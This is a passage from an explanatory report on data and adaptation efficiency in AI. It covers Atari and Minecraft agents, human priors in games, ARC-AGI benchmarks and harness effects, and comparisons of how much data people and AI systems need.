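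Random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the human scores come from professional players, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) adds that these players could practise only for about as long as the agents.

The median score rose from 0.14 for SimPLe in 2019 to 1.09 for EfficientZero in 2021. EfficientZero used 400,000 frames per game, 500 times fewer than DQN. If the two agents performed about equally well, efficiency doubled roughly every nine months between 2015 and 2021, slightly faster than Dorner found. But this comparison is generous, because none of the 26 games requires advanced exploration or memory.

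### Planning inside a learned model

EfficientZero has a world model, a network that learns to predict what the game will do next. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor. One of the agent's networks compresses each screen into a list of numbers called a state. The others predict the next state and reward for any action, suggest good actions, and estimate how much reward is still to come.

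Before each move, the agent simulates several actions in the world model. It runs more simulations on the actions that look best, then plays the one with the best results. It also trains its policy network, which suggests actions, to pick that action directly, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

The agent also learns repeatedly from old experience. A recording shows what happened after each move, but the later moves were made by a weaker version of the agent, so a position that used to lead to a loss may now be a good one. EfficientZero V2 therefore searches again from stored positions with its current networks. It averages this estimate over the simulations:

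value = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·v

The r terms are the rewards the model predicts over H imagined steps, v is the estimated value of the position reached, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Errors in the world model affect the result, so the agent relies on actual rewards early in training and for recent experience.

Agents can also do well without a world model. BBF, an agent from 2023, does not plan ahead. It uses a larger network, trains on each step many times, and periodically resets part of the network to prevent overfitting. Its median score was 0.92, compared with 1.29 for EfficientZero V2.

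### Superhuman on average

Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43, which they call superhuman. The scores they list for individual games have a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so their summary figures seem slightly off. Either mean is a poor guide to how the agent does on a typical game.

| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
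| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 0.6 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.2 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Five games (the top three in the table, plus Krull and Boxing) supply two-thirds of the total, and without them the mean would be about 1.1. The agent beats the human on 15 of the 26 games, but on ten of the other eleven its normalised score is below 0.35. The median doesn't show this split either, because it falls among the games the agent narrowly wins.

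According to the LessWrong post, the big wins are mostly in games of quick reactions with frequent rewards. The failures are mostly in games with mazes, rare rewards or a need for patience. In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it crosses the whole road, so an agent that never gets across has no reward to learn from. The original EfficientZero scored 21.8 on Freeway.

These weaknesses remain in 2026. An agent described in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 1,183 on Alien and 13 on Freeway. In November, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five copies of BBF by averaging their estimates. Using about 8 times the compute, the ensemble raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96. This measure ignores the highest and lowest quarters of scores so that a few easy games can't dominate. Enlarging BBF's single network to a similar total size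 lowered the score to 0.72. Similarly, an ensemble of language models can beat one very large model when text is scarce.

That doesn't look like a record, though, because EfficientZero V2's 2024 scores give an interquartile mean of about 1.3. Feigenbaum and colleagues saved compute by training less often on each step than BBF's developers recommend, so their method might score higher at the recommended rate.

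### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft takes place in a much larger world than an Atari game does, and that world is different each time. Getting a diamond requires a long series of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced human players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum. DreamerV3 learns a world model and practises inside it. In every training run, it found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed of 20 steps a second.

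Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, never played the real Minecraft during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They taught the agent to imitate useful parts of the recordings, then let it improve by trial and error inside the model. When tested in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%.

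Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, with 100 times less data. At least some of the gain came from accurate action labels or newer imitation methods rather than imagined practice, because a simple imitation agent that they trained on part of Dreamer 4's recordings also beat VPT. VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, with the actions guessed by another program.

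The world model needed few action labels, which is more promising for data efficiency because video without recorded actions is far more plentiful than video with them. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still gained at least 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions provides.

### What human players already know

The human players in these comparisons had a lifetime of experience before they started. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much that experience helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then changed the game's appearance without changing its layout or solution. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

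| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| Textures hide what can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, and matching platforms no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
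| All these kinds of visual cue hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay, which suggests that the 20-minute figure understates the difficulty.

To check whether the slowdown occurred just because the altered games were harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what could be climbed did not significantly affect the agent. It took about twice as long to learn when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because image-processing networks have a built-in assumption of visual similarity.

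Prior knowledge explains only part of the gap between people and that agent. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way, so the gap shrank from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. But the players with unfamiliar pictures still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, so the remaining gap isn't due to learning ability alone. The agent was also a 2017 design and far less data-efficient than EfficientZero V2.

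A human score of 1 on Atari 100k therefore represents two hours of practice on top of decades of other learning. The agents started from nothing, which makes their 15 wins more impressive. It also means that some of their failures may come from not knowing what a maze or a key is, rather than from learning slowly. Prior knowledge can also hurt. In another game from Dubey and colleagues, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, while an agent moving at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

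### Whether imagined games count as data

EfficientZero and Dreamer need little real play partly because they practice so much inside their world models. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes real play as serving only to build the model, after which trial and error requires no real-world interaction. The LessWrong post uses these agents to argue that much of the apparent gap in data efficiency between AI and people would close if developers used this kind of learning more.

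Byrnes objects with the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games from 40 million games against itself. If it turned out that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People hardly pay attention to the outside world while replaying a memory or imagining a chess game, so their imagined practice partly replaces real experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes accepts that imagined practice helps when data is scarce and compute is plentiful, but thinks it is mostly irrelevant to comparing AI with people.

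The post suggests that the brain may do something similar, citing evidence that it replays past experiences. A reader asked whether people might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible. Byrnes's point about attention is weaker for sleep, when a person takes in little from outside. Nobody in the exchange could say how many games a human player imagines.

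Imagined games can't add facts about the game that weren't already in the agent's real experience or built-in assumptions, so it makes sense to count them as compute, like the 960 passes over the same text in the q0 experiment. A robotics company whose machines break when they fall cares about how many real attempts learning takes. Judging whether an algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain requires counting both real and imagined play, but Atari 100k counts only real play.

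### What a forecaster can learn from games

The record from games shows that data needs can fall very fast once researchers try to reduce them, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the fall can last. If Dorner's trend for one simulated walking task continued, an agent would learn the task from a single sample by about 2027, which is almost certainly impossible.

The trend also covers tasks that were already achievable. Dorner chose popular benchmarks of moderate difficulty so that many algorithms would reach the target scores, and warned that rates might differ more widely for games where rewards are hard to find. EfficientZero V2's results support that warning, since it plays Breakout well but its data efficiency on Private Eye is close to zero, a difference that a forecaster using the average score would miss.

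The counts leave out data that researchers used while developing a method. When OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 agent with the final design, the agent needed less than a third of the original training time. Researchers have also spent years adjusting their methods on the same 26 Atari games, so a new game might require more data than the scores suggest. DreamerV3 is some evidence against this, because it found diamonds in Minecraft with its default settings.

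Most of these agents also learn each game from scratch, whereas people get better at new games by playing old ones. *Mixture-of-World Models* tested a single model on all the Atari 100k games and got a mean score of 1.10, slightly below the 1.14 its developers measured for STORM, an earlier agent. Using a single model reduces the total model size, but the result doesn't yet show that learning one game reduces the data needed for the next. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 test that ability more directly, in systems that already have broad training.

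For jobs in the physical world, the most useful trend would be in the number of hours a real robot needs to learn a task. Dorner looked for this trend in 2021, but hardly anyone had published results on the existing robotics benchmarks.

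## Few-shot learning and abstraction puzzles

A trained language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when there are only a few examples. The model's parameters do not change, so the examples have no effect on later conversations. Because training is already over, the number of examples the model needs directly measures its adaptation efficiency.

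### Learning from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to this ability in 2020 with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as fitted in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word after the researchers put random punctuation and spaces between its letters. It got 8% right from a description of the task alone, 45% with one worked example and 67% with many. Smaller models improved much less with the same examples. GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, however many examples it saw.

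Later models could process whole books. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a book comes from its translated sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

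It's often unclear whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises a task it saw in pretraining. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and scores on many classification tasks barely fell, which suggests the models were recognising the tasks. Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the answers, so that positive film reviews were labelled negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while the largest ones followed it, so the largest must have learned something from the examples. A good test of adaptation therefore needs tasks that the model can't have seen before.

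### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet tried to design a test of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A program that plays Go very well after millions of games may be unable to learn anything else.

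Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. For a system that reaches a chosen level of skill on one task, the core of the formula is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version averages this over many tasks and ways of learning them, and gives more weight to more valuable skills. All three quantities are amounts of information, based on the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result. Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, so the formula can't be applied directly.

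The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, approximates a measure of learning efficiency by trying to hold solvers' prior knowledge and experience constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, every shape might fall to the bottom, or the largest shape might change colour. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Everyone gets the same examples to learn from, and each puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that people acquire very early in life, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch or contain each other.

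ARC works better for comparing people with each other than for comparing them with language models. In Chollet's formula, a model's pretraining on trillions of tokens belongs in the denominator, as either prior knowledge or experience. An ARC score leaves pretraining out, so it measures only adaptation efficiency.

### From 0% to 91%

Early progress on ARC was slow. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet noted that their scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024), a period in which pretraining grew enormously.

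Two methods of adapting during the test brought much larger gains. The first was test-time training, in which a program rotates and recolours a puzzle's own examples to make more of them, then briefly trains the model on the results before it answers. This raised the best contest score to 53.5% in 2024. The second was reasoning at length. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a test of 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). So o3 needed only a few examples per puzzle, but far more compute to roughly halve its error rate. OpenAI had also trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

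ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules that often involve several steps. The average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. The entry used test-time training on a 4-billion-parameter model. ARC Prize listed somewhat higher scores for commercial models run without the contest's compute limits, with a best of 37.6% for a single model and 54% for a system that repeatedly revised its answers.

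On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The programs had to run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the winning score came from hidden puzzles.

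*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which helps explain how the scores rose so fast. Several copies of a language model independently write programs that transform the grids, and test them on the examples. Another step then inspects the results and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran for twelve hours on four modest chips, but its model had 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as the 2025 winner's. Frieder's team compressed the model to fit. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, but a much better pretrained model was probably one of the most important.

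### Puzzles as pictures

Language models may have struggled with ARC partly because of the way they received the puzzles. A program usually converts each grid to a string of numbers, so two cells that touch vertically can end up dozens of tokens apart. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the grids as images instead. They trained a small image-processing network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, then used test-time training on each new puzzle. An ensemble of such networks, which used no language, solved 60.4% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, close to the average human score.

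If a small vision network can do that, GPT-4o's 5% score is doubtful evidence about abstract reasoning in general. But perception doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's o3 was given the same kind of text and scored far higher, so reasoning at length clearly helped too.

Other researchers have studied data efficiency by attempting ARC without pretraining. CompressARC, an entry that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, trains a tiny network on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. It solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the puzzles it was tested on, and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

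Vakde considers ARC unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if one excludes language models and systems trained on large amounts of synthetic data. That still seems right in December 2026, although the gap is closing. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The systems above 85% have far more compute and pretraining data, so pretraining alone may not explain the difference, but it suggests that these systems learned much of their ability to adapt in advance.

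### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games wait for each move, so reflexes don't matter, and the designers required that random play win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

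Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, then

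level score = (h/a)²

If a human takes 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 1%. An AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50% was too generous for a system that takes twice as many actions as a person. The 1% score can't occur in official tests because, to limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. Any level it completes therefore earns at least 4%.

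Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or 6.7%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. A low score can therefore mean that a model learned slowly, or that it learned the early levels quickly and never worked out the rest.

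ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains two scoring rules that the foundation changed in April 2026. The baseline for each level had been the second-best human player, but a lucky guess by that player could make the baseline unreasonably hard to match. The foundation replaced it with the median of the players who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level could make up for a slightly inefficient one. (The published formula squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which would allow 132%.) A game's total still can't exceed 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point at the time.

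### Six months from launch to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported little change. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

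| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

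Contest entries, which must run offline on a single chip, also improved quickly. Tufa Labs won a small preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the screen. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tests guesses about a game with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs to files. It doesn't train parameters on the test games, so it keeps everything it learns about a game in those files and its prompt.

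Astra's action counts are more informative than its score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that with the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it thought an AI would need much more exploration, even in games it could finish.

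Given that pattern, most of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% probably came from completing levels that earlier models never finished, rather than from taking fewer actions on levels they could already complete. The rise is therefore not a 13-fold gain in adaptation efficiency.

### What the harness remembers

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, also mixes two harnesses. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in two months and can't be explained by the harness.

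OpenAI had studied the problem in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. In compaction, the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

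News coverage compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol's figure is for the public games, which are easier. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

The foundation's results for Astra show how much memory matters. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model with reasoning switched off has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while a model on the low setting does some of that work in hidden reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep.

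Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and no one developed them for this test, even though models from different companies then run under different conditions. The foundation now reports both kinds of score, but it still thinks a truly general system should manage with the standard harness by deciding for itself which notes to keep.

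The adapter seems better than the standard harness for measuring adaptation efficiency. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also learn a game badly, but their performance would not be a good measure of how quickly people learn. The standard harness is useful for the narrower purpose of comparing how well different models perform with the same limited memory.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a harness designed for these games. The harness has models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol models scored 95.35% on the public games this way without any change to their parameters, but the strategy came from people. The procedure also reran any game with a score below 80 using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result.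 Actions in the discarded attempt didn't count, so these scores don't measure performance on first contact with a game.

Such strategies may not carry over to other games, either. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could read the grids well enough as text, so perception was probably a smaller obstacle here than in the original puzzles.

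### Which human is the baseline

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person scores 100%. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

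OpenAI estimates from the same kind of records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a lower human figure, but the estimate fits the completion rate. By that estimate, Astra beat the average person even with the standard harness, scoring 62.7% on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. Sol scored 38.3% with better memory, not far below the human average.

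The baseline for action counts is stricter than it sounds, because it includes only people who completed the level. On the later levels of a hard game, those are the best players, and there are so few of them that the baseline is also noisy. If only two people completed a level, the foundation's rule uses the slower one's action count as the baseline.

In another way, the baseline is lenient. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for using few actions, so they had little reason to avoid pressing a key just to see what happened. Astra could reason at length before each move, and the test doesn't count reasoning as an action. Some of the 51.7% saving in actions may therefore reflect a different balance between thinking and experimenting. A fairer comparison would pay people to use fewer actions, but nobody appears to have run one.

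Like Atari 100k, the test doesn't count imagined play. A model can write a simulator of a game and search it for a solution, trying thousands of moves without taking an action in the real game, so the action count doesn't show how much computation the model used. Astra's best run cost an average of about $340 per game across the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

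### Practice on similar games

A model could also do well because it has practised on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such puzzles, the model may have seen many that differ only slightly from a "new" one.

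In Chollet's terms, practising on puzzles adds to the system's experience and makes the remaining puzzles easier to generalise to, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice also inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks.

ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against practice on similar games. The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the other games in the set, and the private games use many rules that never appear in the public ones. But a developer could generate thousands of small grid games with hidden rules. Contestants train for the test openly, and one of Frieder's final ARC-AGI-3 entries used parameters trained with reinforcement learning. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't establish how much similar practice Astra had.

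Practice is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Models from three companies now score about 50% or more even with the standard harness, and over the same period AI also made big advances in work that looks nothing like these games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities behind recent AI results in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Still, all three companies may have trained on many artificial games because that improves agents in general. In that case, Astra would be very efficient at learning small grid games but less efficient at learning other things. Testing it on a kind of task that no developer had anticipated would help distinguish these explanations.

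### Fast learners that took trillions of tokens to train

Efficient adaptation doesn't imply efficient pretraining. Astra learned new games in about half as many actions as the human baseline, while companies were still pretraining models on tens of trillions of tokens. Heavy pretraining may be why models adapt so well. GPT-3 gained more from examples than smaller models did, and systems trained only on ARC puzzles remain far behind those built on large language models. Some researchers argue that human learning should be compared with in-context learning rather than pretraining, but the ARC results alone can't settle that.

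For many uses, adaptation efficiency is the relevant measure. A company that wants a model to learn its unusual accounting system cares how many examples the model needs, and the developer has already paid for the pretraining. But a model that adapts well may still need an enormous amount of text to learn a field in the first place. Astra's result concerns adaptation, so it is not a sign that models will soon need less training data.

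The speed of the change is a reason to be cautious about using such tests for forecasts. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that AI systems struggled to do consistently well on the games without a lot of help from outside software. Less than five months later, the foundation reported that Astra had surpassed human parity on its own measure. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the scores up to May, which were all below 1%. Because the score gives almost no credit for partial understanding, it stayed near zero while models improved and then rose very quickly.

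Counting actions directly would avoid the cap at 100%, but progress would soon reach another limit. Even a player who already knows the rules needs a minimum number of moves to finish a level, so a system that has halved the human number can't keep halving it. The compute or data needed to train a model can fall much further, which makes it better for tracking a long-term trend.

The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and people were expected to finish most of them within minutes. The foundation says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

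## Comparing how much data humans and AI systems need

The widest known gap in data efficiency is between AI systems and people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words between birth and adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million-fold difference. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mostly supplied more and better data.

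A million-fold difference is at the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times a person's total. These ratios count each word as one token, although the average English word takes slightly more.

The human figure is also rough. It assumes a constant 2,000 words an hour for about 15 waking hours a day over 18 years. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, which fits Patel's rate. But recordings of children under four suggest they hear only a few million words a year from adults. If that rate is also typical of later childhood, the gap is several times wider.

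None of these ratios is an efficiency multiplier, because people and models don't reach the same performance. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions in law, chemistry and programming, which no adult learns to do from 200 million words. People also do worse than models when measured by loss. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by Gwern, points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. The gap therefore depends on the skill, and for some skills it may not favour people.

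### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Patel also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have collected data from whole fleets of cars. The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave. Patel argues that even if all 16 years count as training data, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

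Arithmetic supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour and 15 waking hours a day.

| Fleet | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
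|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000-fold | 76-fold |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million-fold | 3,800-fold |

Fleet mileage is a poor measure of how much data the companies needed. They probably train on a small selection of what their cars record, which would narrow the gap with human learners, but Waymo's billions of simulated training miles would widen it. The comparison is also uneven because a driverless taxi has to drive much better than a teenager who has just passed a driving test.

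The June 2026 LessWrong post that discusses game-playing agents also argues that most of the apparent human advantage comes from unfair comparisons. For example, it argues that self-driving cars need so much data partly because their software has to run on a small computer. A smaller network generally needs more data to perform equally well. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, while the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons.

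Steven Byrnes agrees that a person's 30 hours of driving practice can't be compared with a fleet's driving records, but replies that AI would still do worse than humans in a fair comparison. No known algorithm can train on the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

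The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, or about 17,500 hours if the driving is continuous. That is almost 900 times the teenager's practice, but only a fifth of the time the teenager has been awake. Nobody has built such a system, but if it worked, it would support the view that much of the gap comes from hardware limits and unequal starting points.

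### What evolution could have stored

People might need little data because evolution has already done some of the learning. Frank (2023) lists this as one of three possible explanations for human efficiency. Infants may be born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or with brain structures that help them acquire it quickly. If so, a child's 200 million words would be more like the last stage of a model's training than all of it.

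Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network, at 3 gigabytes compared with terabytes for leading models. The genome is even smaller than he says, since 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. Even if all of it described the brain, it would have one bit for every 25,000 synapses, so evolution can't have set each synapse individually.

But evolution could have set the things a researcher chooses before training, such as the network's layout, learning rule and rewards. Patel thinks this is the closer analogy. The LessWrong post gives curiosity as an example of a useful inherited reward. Atari agents long failed at games where points are rare, until researchers added a built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Such a reward helped Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games.

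The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could store in it, but even a small genome could encode a way of learning that needs far less data. Similarly, a few hundred lines of code can define a transformer, and switching from LSTMs to transformers greatly reduced the compute needed. Evolution could therefore explain much of humans' data efficiency without making the comparison unfair, because if people inherit a better way of learning, AI still lacks that advantage. Researchers also ran many experiments to find today's AI designs, and those aren't counted as a model's training data.

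It's unclear what better learning method the brain might use. Gwern notes that researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none has beaten backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. The human brain also looks much like a larger version of other primates' brains, with no obvious new mechanism. These observations are only weak evidence that the brain has no better method, because neuroscientists don't yet know what learning rule it uses.

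### What the senses add

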